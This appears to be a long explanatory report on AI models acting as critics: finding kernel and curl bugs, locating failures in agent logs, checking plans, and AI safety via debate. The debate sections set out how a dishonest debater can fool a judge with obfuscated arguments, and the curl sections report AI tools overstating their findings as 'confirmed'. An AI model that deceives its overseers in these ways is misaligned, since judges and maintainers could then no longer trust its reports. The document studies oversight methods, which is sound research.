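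o3 found the known bug in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no bug. Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false, although his figures add up to 102. By these figures, about 22% of o3's reports were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

If each run has an 8% chance of finding the bug, a user would need 28 runs for a 90% chance of finding it at least once, and those runs would also produce about 8 false reports. That might be acceptable for a serious kernel bug. But this was an easy version of the search, because Heelan had told o3 what kind of bug to look for and given it a piece of code that contained one.

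He then gave o3 the code for all the commands at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. It found the known bug in only 1 run out of 100. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding it at least once would take about 230 runs. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but one success is too few to estimate its size. The longer input also contained at least one other bug, and a run that reported only that one would have counted as a miss.

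The other bug was new to Heelan. The kernel allows two connections to share one session, and if one logs off, the code releases the user's record even though the other may still be using it. Finding the bug required working out how simultaneous connections could interfere with each other. Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

o3's report also showed him that his own repair for the first bug was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the record straight after releasing it. The logoff code already did this and was still unsafe, because another connection could use the record in the short time between the two operations. When Heelan went back to o3's reports on the first bug, he found that some had made his mistake and others had noticed the problem. He doubts that he would have seen this if he had been relying on o3 from the start, because with so many false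 reports he might not have read each one carefully enough. False alarms can therefore hide correct information even from someone who opens every report.

### Invalid reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

curl began paying for reports of security bugs in 2019. Six years later Stenberg, who posts online as bagder, counted 520 reports, of which 78 described real vulnerabilities and 104 described bugs that weren't security problems. He classed only 11 as "AI slop", so people had sent plenty of invalid reports without obvious help from a model.

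The proportions had changed by July 2025, when Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. At 5%, the team has to read 20 reports for each real one, which would take 30 hours by his lowest estimate. The slop figure is probably too low, because he suspected AI in many other bad reports but couldn't prove it. His public list of examples includes a claimed buffer overflow in a server that curl uses only for its own tests.

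According to LWN, a Linux news site, Stenberg tried asking reporters on a form whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open new accounts, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that the project received seven submissions in sixteen hours in January 2026. The bounty ended on 1 February. Stenberg had recognised earlier that removing the money might also drive away some skilled researchers.

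### Hundreds of genuine bugs from AI tools

The curl project was also receiving very good reports from other people who used AI. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a valid report from Google's Big Sleep team in August 2025, followed by a list of more than 200 possible problems from Joshua Rogers, who had used the AI code analyser ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle sent a confirmed vulnerability and further lists. curl's maintainers already ran several conventional analysers and a fuzzer continuously, and had fixed everything those tools reported.

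One of the newly found bugs was a memory leak that had been in the code for over a decade. It occurred only if a server sent a login message of the wrong length, so ordinary tests never reached it. The AI tools could also examine code without building it, which let them check combinations of options and operating systems that the other analysers had hardly covered.

By mid-October the maintainers had sorted 809 possible problems from ZeroPath and Aisle. They had confirmed and fixed about 15%, according to Stenberg's email *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. This precision is almost the same as in the invented example, but most of the other 85% were probably not false alarms in the same sense. Stenberg says remarkably few items on the first list were completely wrong, and many that the team rejected were real but too minor to fix.

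The lists also took less work to sort than formal vulnerability reports. Two people did most of the sorting for the first list and finished within a couple of days, which is far less time per item than a bounty submission takes. Stenberg says each submission occupies three or four people for half an hour or more.

### Reports by the models of 2026

The invalid reports had almost disappeared by spring 2026. API Evangelist (2026) reprints a post in which Stenberg says the quality of reports changed in March, when curl returned to the reporting site it had used for the bounty. The end of bounty payments may have caused this, but the models had also improved by then, and nobody ran an experiment to separate the two explanations.

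Someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, one of the most publicised bug finders, used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for the maintainers, who received the results on 6 May. Stenberg (2026) says in *curl up 2026 summary* that the analysis listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described.

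In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a reproducer, meaning an input or program that triggers the problem. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. In the remaining report, the model had the issue backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

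| Claimed vulnerabilities | Number | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Real problems of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty reports, first six years | 520 | 15% | 35% |
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 20% | 40% |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 91% |

OSS-Scanner's precision is by far the best in the table if ordinary bugs count as flaws, and the worst if they don't. The maintainers had also raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability by November, so some of the 36 might have qualified earlier in the year. They sometimes change their verdicts, too. In April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as "just a bug" (*[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

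He says many of the ordinary bugs depend on sequences of options that nobody is likely to use. Someone still has to judge each one. The team can't ignore every low-severity report, because the CVE programme, which runs the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, allows appeals that could lead to someone else adding the entry.

Better reports have not reduced the maintainers' workload. By late May they were receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and the reports were long and detailed. A real vulnerability also takes more work than a false report, because after verifying it someone has to write a fix, trace when the bug appeared and publish an advisory. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, the same number found through the bounty between 2019 and July 2025.

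The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, calls this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. In late October the maintainers began asking people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public so that outsiders could help assess them, but this also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

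### Requiring a reproducer

Maintainers can test a bug report by running its reproducer, and most false alarms would fail that test. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using OSS-Scanner reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The report included a complete environment for triggering the bug, and the security team confirmed it within hours. Reproducers used to be among the hardest parts of a report to prepare, but Stenberg says they now take "a prompt or two".

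They don't settle whether a bug matters. All 45 of OSS-Scanner's claims came with one, and 40 still weren't vulnerabilities in the maintainers' view.

A rule that rejects every report without a reproducer will reject some reports of real flaws. In September 2025, Rogers correctly reported a possible buffer overflow in the code that curl used for one kind of secure file transfer. Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, explains that nobody could trigger it because the change that introduced it had also introduced a second bug, which stopped the feature from working. Repairing only the second bug would have exposed users to the first. The maintainers removed the feature.

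Requiring a reproducer would probably also exclude some bugs that depend on timing. The logoff bug that o3 found occurs only if one connection uses the record in the brief period after the other releases it, so a correct reproducer might fail on most attempts. The AI Cyber Challenge's similar rule excluded bugs that don't make a program visibly misbehave. If the critic in the invented example could produce reproducers for 6 of its 8 real bugs and none of its false ones, requiring them would raise its precision from 14% to 100% and lower its recall from 80% to 60%.

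### A second critic

Another model can try to refute each report before a person sees it, as OSVerify's second agent does for proofs. Suppose this model rejects 90% of the false reports and 10% of the real ones. About 7 real reports and 5 false ones would remain, so precision would be 59% and recall would fall to 72%.

The gain depends on the two critics making different mistakes. If both make the same mistake on half of the false alarms, the second critic will approve all of those, leaving about 27 false reports and a precision of only 21%. Stenberg notes that AI analysers rely on comments in code, so an outdated comment can lead them to report a bug that doesn't exist. A second critic that reads the same comment may well make the same mistake.

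At curl, people acted as the second critic for the five Mythos findings and rejected four. Their verdicts were probably more reliable than a model's, but the review took them several hours. Stenberg doesn't report how often the team rejects a vulnerability that later proves real.

### Ranking by confidence

A critic can also attach a confidence to each report, and the maintainers can read only those above some level. This is the criterion from signal detection theory again. Recall of 80% with a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a *d′* of about 2.5, and raising the criterion from there gives:

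| False-alarm rate | Real bugs reported, of 10 | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.0 | 50 | 14% |
| 1% | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 1 | 73% |

To get a list that is mostly right, the maintainers have to give up about two-thirds of the bugs the critic could have reported.

Something like this may have happened with Mythos. Besides the five claimed vulnerabilities, the scan listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false alarms, and Stenberg presumes that the threshold for certainty was rather high. But Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which Aisle says it found. If all 18 were already in the code that Mythos scanned, the model had found about 6% of them. Some may have been newer, and the comparison is between one scan and weeks of work by many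 people, so the figure is weak evidence of what the model could find with more attempts.

Heelan set a high threshold for reporting bugs by asking o3 to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. o3 reported no bug in 66 runs on code that contained one. He didn't run the same test without the instruction, and says he has no idea whether it helped.

Ranking reports by confidence is useful only if the confidence reflects how likely each report is to be correct. Mythos labelled all five of its main findings "confirmed", so the team couldn't tell from the labels which to read first. People seeking a reward also have a reason to exaggerate. According to LWN, Stenberg said in a talk that this was why every report was labelled critical. Maintainers could instead rank a tool's reports by how often its earlier reports of the same kind proved right, though they would first have to check many of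 those earlier reports.

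## Finding the wrong step in agent runs and plans

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and using each result to choose the next action. Its log records the actions and results. When a run fails, finding the step that caused the failure is often harder than finding the bad step in a proof. Some mistakes do no harm because the agent repairs them, while others cause trouble only many steps later.

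Suppose a user asks an agent for the average price of a company's products in 2025. At step 2 the agent mistypes a web address, gets an error message and corrects it. At step 4 it downloads a file called "prices", which contains the prices for 2024. At step 9 it displays the first few rows, which show the year, but carries on. At step 15 it gives the wrong average. The arithmetic is correct, so checking the last few steps doesn't reveal the mistake. One reader might blame step 4, where the agent chose the wrong file. Another might say the choice was reasonable given the file's name, and the mistake was ignoring the year at step 9.

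*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for such cases. Its test set, Who&When, contains 184 labelled failures of multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different roles share a task. An annotator imagines replacing a mistake with a correct action and continuing correctly from there. If the run would then succeed, the mistake is decisive, and the rule selects the earliest decisive mistake. In the price example, it selects step 4 over step 9. Taken literally, it would even select the mistyped address at step 2, because a run that continued correctly from there would also succeed. In practice, the annotators looked for the most severe mistakes.

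Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per log. They sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used, to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. *RecordRoute* (2026) handles such disputes by allowing a label to include several acceptable agents and steps, so a label for the price example could accept both step 4 and step 9.

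### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the decisive step. In the first, the model read the whole log at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

Most of the logs came from automatically designed systems and had no more than ten steps. The rest came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and had up to 130 steps. The results are for GPT-4o without access to the correct answer to the task. The token counts are for the Magentic-One logs.

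| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, Magentic-One | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | n/a |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the agent at fault, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour. But an agent may act many times, so naming the right one can still leave many steps to search. On the short logs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the decisive step. Reading step by step did best on the Magentic-One logs, but there were only about 58 of these, and it found five of the decisive steps while the other two methods found two and four.

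Halving works well when a critic can test the result in the middle of a proof, as in the worked model. In these logs, GPT-4o had no such test, so it had to judge which half looked worse. Finding one step among 64 takes six of these judgments, all of which must be right. If each is independently right 80% of the time, halving finds the step 26% of the time.

Reading step by step has a different weakness, because one false alarm ends the search. If the model wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, it will get past 40 sound steps only 13% of the time. This fits the finding that step-by-step reading lost accuracy especially quickly as logs got longer. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy. Accuracy also fell with length on DeltaBench, though long runs may be harder for other reasons too.

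A rough location can still save a person time. On the Magentic-One logs, whole-log reading came within five steps of the decisive one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading and 36% for halving. Someone could then read eleven steps instead of a hundred. A combined method, which read the whole log to choose an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, found 12% of the decisive steps but used about 149,000 tokens, nearly nine times as many as whole-log reading alone.

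Every run in Who&When failed, so a critic can assume that each one contains a decisive mistake. The test doesn't measure how often a critic would falsely report such a mistake in a successful run.

### Many errors in one trace

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find every error in a run. Their 148 traces, or detailed logs, contain 841 labelled errors, almost six per trace. Some traces come from agents answering research questions and others from an agent fixing software. In one trace, an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent, but its code only printed the request. A reader who didn't check the code could easily miss this.

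The research traces averaged about 287,000 tokens and the software traces 617,000. The longest trace had 7.5 million. Three of the eight models tested couldn't fit the software traces into their input. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 55% for locating errors in the research traces and 24% in the software traces. When it had to give both the location and the type of error, its scores fell to 18% and 5%.

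Scores were lower on longer traces, but more reasoning helped. On the research traces, o3's location score rose from 33% at its lowest reasoning setting to 54% at its highest. Some kinds of error were much harder to find than others. Nearly all the models completely failed to identify cases where an agent lost track of earlier information or instructions, which a reader can notice only by comparing distant parts of the trace.

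Many of the 841 errors labelled in TRAIL didn't determine whether the run succeeded. About 42% were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and some of these had little effect. Labelling and checking a trace took nearly two hours, but the annotators didn't verify information from outside the trace, so they could have marked a step as sound when the agent accurately copied a false claim from a website. Only four traces had no labelled errors, so TRAIL provides little evidence about false alarms on clean runs.

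### Agent logs in 2026

The models in both studies are now old. The strongest models on *CatchBench* were right about half the time, far more often than GPT-4o was on Who&When. But the two studies used different runs, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

Newer methods try to give the critic more structure. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps, then checks the steps around its first choice before answering. It reports consistent gains on Who&When with three models. In the price example, such a search could trace the average back to the file it came from. Another method, AgentRx, has a model write rules that a correct run should satisfy and checks every step against them, according to the survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). One rule might require every price to be from 2025. A judge then reads the list of violations, which is much shorter than the log.

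### Simulating a plan

A plan lists actions before anyone carries them out. If the rules of the task are precise enough, a program can find an impossible step without any judgement. Suppose a laboratory robot has one clean beaker and has to fill two vials with different solutions. A model proposes this plan:

1. Pick up the beaker.
2. Mix solution A in the beaker.
3. Pour solution A into vial 1.
4. Mix solution B in the beaker.
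5. Pour solution B into vial 2.

Each step looks sensible by itself. But mixing requires a clean beaker, and step 2 used up the only one.

A plan validator finds this by keeping track of the state, meaning the facts that are true at each point. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it, and effects, which add facts to the state or remove them. If *s* is the state and *a* is an action, the rule is

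$$s_t = \big(s_{t-1} \setminus \text{removed}(a_t)\big) \cup \text{added}(a_t), \qquad \text{provided that } \text{preconditions}(a_t) \subseteq s_{t-1}$$

| Step | Preconditions | State of the beaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaker on the shelf | Held, clean, empty |
| 2 | Beaker held, clean, empty | Held, dirty, contains A |
| 3 | Beaker held, contains A | Held, dirty, empty |
| 4 | Beaker held, **clean**, empty | Impossible |

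VAL, the standard validator for plans written in the formal language PDDL, identifies the first action whose preconditions fail (*Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, 2026). A validator of this kind stops at step 4 of the example plan and reports that the beaker isn't clean. If every action were possible, it would finish by checking whether both vials were full.

The work this check takes grows in proportion to the plan's length. If each action has at most four preconditions, a five-step plan needs at most 20 precondition checks and a 1,000-step plan at most 4,000. Each also needs a check of the goal. Unlike the noisy critic in the worked model, the validator doesn't raise more false alarms on longer plans, because it applies the rules exactly.

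Even here, the first impossible step may not be the one to change. If the laboratory has a sink, the robot can wash the beaker between steps 3 and 4. If it doesn't, the plan has to change earlier, perhaps by having the robot pick up a second container at step 1.

### Language models as plan checkers

Because VAL's verdicts are reliable, researchers can use them to score how well language models check plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 wrote plans for Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. It then checked each plan and tried again if it found a problem, for up to 15 rounds. Of the 100 final plans, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 approved 38 of those. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans.

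This test exaggerates how lenient GPT-4 was, because the process stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so most of the final plans were ones it had just approved. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran a larger test in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, counting errors on 500 plans from each of two versions of the puzzle. The second version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same rules but disguises the names of actions and facts. For example, one action is called "succumb".

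| | Invalid plans accepted | Valid plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |

GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld plans were 79.6% accurate, while rejecting every plan would have been 79.4% accurate. Mystery Blocksworld changes only the names in Blocksworld, which makes no difference to VAL, so GPT-4 evidently relied on the familiar words as well as the rules. Its critiques also often misstated whether an action's preconditions were met.

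Rejecting valid plans hurt GPT-4's results when it used its own verdicts to decide whether to try again. On Mystery Blocksworld, its success rate fell from 4% with a single attempt to 0% with self-checking. On ordinary Blocksworld, self-checking raised the rate from 40% to 55%, but feedback from VAL about the first error raised it to 87%. Much of that gain came from using VAL to decide when to stop. GPT-4 succeeded 72% of the time when the team repeated the original request without feedback, up to 25 times, until VAL accepted a plan.

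Better instructions later made models much better at checking plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro to do in prose what VAL does: copy out each action's preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-checking with worked examples raised the success rate from 49.8% to 85.5%. A vote of five checks raised it to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% the model reached with VAL's verdicts.

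On a harder set, the team removed parts of the instructions to see which mattered. Ten rounds of self-checking raised success from about 56% to 79.5% with the full instructions, but only to 57.5% when the team asked only for a general evaluation of the plan. Most of the remaining errors were invalid plans that the model accepted. Gemini 1.5 Pro wasn't trained to reason at length, so the improvement came from making it simulate the plan.

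Reasoning models have since become much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems, some of which required more than 1,000 steps. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all the names in the problems were disguised.

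These models wrote valid plans with hundreds of steps, which suggests that they can keep track of a changing state far better than GPT-4 could. But the researchers checked every plan with the validator VAL and didn't test the models as plan checkers. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, so a user without a validator would need another way to tell which of its plans to trust.

### Plans without a formal model

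VAL can only be as reliable as the task description. If the description left out that mixing makes the beaker dirty, VAL would accept the original five-step plan. Language models can now write these descriptions from ordinary requests, which adds another source of mistakes. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) tests a system that accepts a model-written description only if a planner can solve it, VAL approves the plan, and an AI critic finds no problem. The paper separately compares the accepted descriptions with reference versions, because a description can pass all these checks and still differ from the intended task.

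Most plans that people want to check, such as those for a clinical trial or an office move, have no formal description. For these, Stechly and colleagues suggest using several partial critics, each checking what it can, and treating their agreement as verification. For an office move, one critic might check the budget and another might check the timetable for clashes, but both could approve a plan that assumes the furniture will fit in the new building's lift.

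An unstated assumption is hard to find for the same reason as a missing case in a proof. Suppose the robot's plan now includes washing the beaker, but solution A leaves a residue that water doesn't remove and that ruins solution B. A chemist who has used solution A might spot the problem immediately, but a critic without that knowledge could simulate all six steps perfectly and repeatedly without ever finding it.

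## Debate, and the error nobody can locate

A judge who would never notice the residue in the robot's plan could probably understand the problem in a minute if a chemist pointed it out. Debate relies on flaws being easier to understand than to find. One AI model defends an answer, another attacks it, and the judge examines only the point they end up disagreeing on.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train models on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. In one example, two models, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument, rather than listing every consideration, until they reach something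 the judge can settle. A debater who abandons that line loses. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate could find a flaw in a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding model traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to one call to a software library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can check which version the company runs without reading the rest of the code.

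### Halving a 200-step argument

Suppose Alice defends a 200-step calculation whose only mistake is at step 53, and Bob knows where it is. Alice states her result after step 100. Bob says this result is already wrong, so the debate moves to steps 1–100. Alice then states her result after step 50, which Bob accepts, so the mistake must be in steps 51–100. The next six rounds narrow the range to steps 51–75, 51–63, 51–57, 51–54, 53–54 and finally 53. After these eight rounds, the judge only has to decide whether step 53 follows from the result of step 52, which both debaters accept.

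Without a challenger, a perfect critic needed 100.5 checks on average to find the flaw. Debate also helps a judge who makes mistakes. At *d′* = 2, the judge in the worked model was right 84% of the time when the suspect step was known and 56% when the flaw could be anywhere.

But someone still has to search for the flaw, and every choice has to be right, as when GPT-4o searched agent logs by halving them. If Bob picks the correct half 80% of the time, independently at each step, he reaches the flaw in only 17% of debates, compared with one in 200 if he guesses.

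A dishonest challenger can also benefit from choosing where the judge looks. If the calculation is sound, Bob can pick the step the judge is most likely to mistake for a flaw. In the worked model, the worst-looking of 200 sound steps usually looked worse than a typical flawed one. Alice can defend the step, but the judge has to be reliable even on steps Bob chose because they are confusing.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) includes a small test of how debate can direct a judge's attention. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. When the judge saw six pixels, the competition raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

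The paper's mathematical result is much more ambitious. Irving and colleagues show that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2³⁰⁰. Alice gives a total for the whole range and one for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-totals must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After about 300 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

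The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Nobody can count the primes below 2³⁰⁰ exactly, so a real Bob wouldn't know which half-total was wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, but finding the error can still be impossible for Bob.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions. The judges had to pass a critical reasoning test but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debates would be about something they couldn't judge alone. At first, dishonest debaters could win by being evasive or changing what they meant by a word. The team introduced rules against these tactics. For example, a debater could ask what an earlier statement meant, and a teammate of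 the person who made it had to answer without seeing the rest of the debate.

The team found no fix for another tactic, which they call an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater gives a long argument with many plausible parts, at least one of which is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong, but neither debater knows which part is false.

Factoring gives a simple example. A computer can quickly show that a 617-digit number isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two large, well-chosen primes, nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 200 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can prove that Alice's conclusion is wrong, but he can't say which range to examine without finding a factor. Even if he guesses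 the right range, it contains far too many numbers for the judge to check, so Alice can divide it into 200 smaller ranges and make him guess again.

A debater can also build such an argument out of ordinary claims. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false conclusion *F*. She picks a related claim *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true and argues:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

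Exactly one of these statements is false, but if nobody knows whether *A* is true, nobody knows which one. Alice can then support each statement with two more in the same way. Barnes and Christiano show that exactly one of the resulting four statements is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. After eight rounds there are 256 statements, each with a 1 in 256 chance of being false. The judge would suspect a trick if *A* were about a distant digit of π, but in the physics debates the claims were relevant to the question and sounded like ones an honest debater would make.

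### Why the judge can't tell

The honest debater's best reply to an obfuscated argument is that it contains a flaw that nobody can locate, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. A judge who accepts this objection will reject long sound arguments whenever someone raises it, while a judge who dismisses it will let obfuscated arguments succeed.

As in the worked model, checking a few steps hardly helps. If there is an even chance that a 200-step argument has a single flaw, the judge has to check at least 190 steps perfectly and find no flaw to bring that chance below 5%, which is the work debate was supposed to avoid.

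This is the hardest kind of flaw to find. The critics in earlier sections could usually tell flawed steps from sound ones at least some of the time. Here the flawed step looks just like the others to both debaters, so *d′* is zero, and rereading can't raise it.

The honest debater could argue that the other side has deliberately made the flaw impossible to find. This might work for factoring, because experts know that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't think that example would defeat debate in practice. In physics, an expert may find an argument suspicious only because it approaches the problem in an unusually messy way, and that intuition is hard to justify to a judge who has never solved such problems. Sound arguments can also be long. One of the team's honest arguments had about 30 parts when less than half of it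 was written.

Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. Their post gives examples but doesn't measure how often such arguments would fool a judge or how often another expert could find the flaw. They conclude that debate can verify an argument if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or if its conclusion can be wrong only when many parts are wrong. For example, if a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 50 of its 200 supporting claims are false, checking 11 claims at random gives at least a 95% chance of finding a false one whenever the conclusion is wrong.

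### Writing out the whole argument

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to make one debater, Alice, write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater, Bob, reads all of it and points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step.

This prevents obfuscation because Alice can no longer claim that a huge range contains no factors without writing out every division, which is impossible for a 617-digit number. Bob can check every step she does write, so he can find any flaw.

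The paper proves that if a person could verify an answer in *T* steps, the judge in a debate needs to answer only a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the judge is reliable on individual steps, although a version of the result allows the judge's answers to be partly random.

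The drawback is that *T* may be enormous. A model might use skills it learned in training to reach an answer quickly, while an argument that a person can follow takes millions of steps. If an argument has 200 parts, each part rests on 200 claims, and each claim takes 200 steps to justify, the full argument has 8 million steps. In the original form of debate, the debaters would explore one path through these steps, but here Alice has to write out all 8 million and Bob has to check them.

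### Giving probabilities instead of a location

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to keep the short debate without making Bob find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the problem into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right. She then picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process for it.
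4. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

Alice is rewarded according to how wrong Bob's estimate was, but only if she correctly predicts the direction of his error. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses the same amount.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that the number is certainly not prime but that each of the 200 ranges has a 99.5% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one of Alice's claims to be false. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 99.5% is too low. If the debate went on to reveal the truth about that range, her average reward would be

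$$\frac{199}{200} \times 0.005 - \frac{1}{200} \times 0.995 = 0$$

Alice usually gains a little, but she occasionally picks the range with the factor and loses a lot. She can't profit from Bob's uncertainty unless she knows more than he does about where the flaw is.

The paper's soundness theorem covers any strategy Alice might use. It proves that there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power than Alice whose estimates she can't reliably tell from the truth. Her average payoff then satisfies

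$$\text{payoff} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

Here *d* is the number of rounds of division, *η* is an error that Bob can shrink with more computation, and *ρ* (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to small doubts. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, the completeness theorem guarantees her an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. Together, the theorems mean that Alice does best by answering correctly whenever she has such arguments for nearly all the questions.

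### What stability asks of an argument

An argument is *ρ*-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to much doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, however those errors are related to one another,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\varepsilon$$

Suppose 200 of 300 studies show that a drug works, and we conclude that most studies do. That conclusion would be false only if at least 50 of the 200 positive studies were wrong. If a random 50 were wrong, each positive study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly fail. This is the worst case, so *ρ* = 1/0.25 = 4.

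Suppose a proof has 200 steps, all correct and all necessary. If one step chosen at random were wrong, the proof would certainly fail, but each step would have only a 0.5% chance of being the wrong one. The proof's *ρ* is therefore 1/0.005 = 200.

A dishonest Bob can exploit this difference. To deny the conclusion about the drug, he has to give some sound study at least a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can pick that study and show that his estimate is far too high. But he can reject the proof with only half a percentage point of doubt about each step, so Alice can gain very little by challenging any one step. Bob's estimates for this sound proof would look just like his honest estimates for the false argument about factors.

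The protocol deals with this by rejecting unstable arguments, whether or not they are sound, so some correct answers will fail. The soundness theorem doesn't require stability, so obfuscation can't help a dishonest Alice. Repeatedly halving a proof doesn't help. Each division has *ρ* = 2, but a 200-step proof needs eight rounds, so the guaranteed payoff is only 1/2⁹, or 1/512.

This is a serious limitation for the outputs discussed in earlier sections, since one wrong step can ruin a proof or a plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, Alice could provide so many tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.

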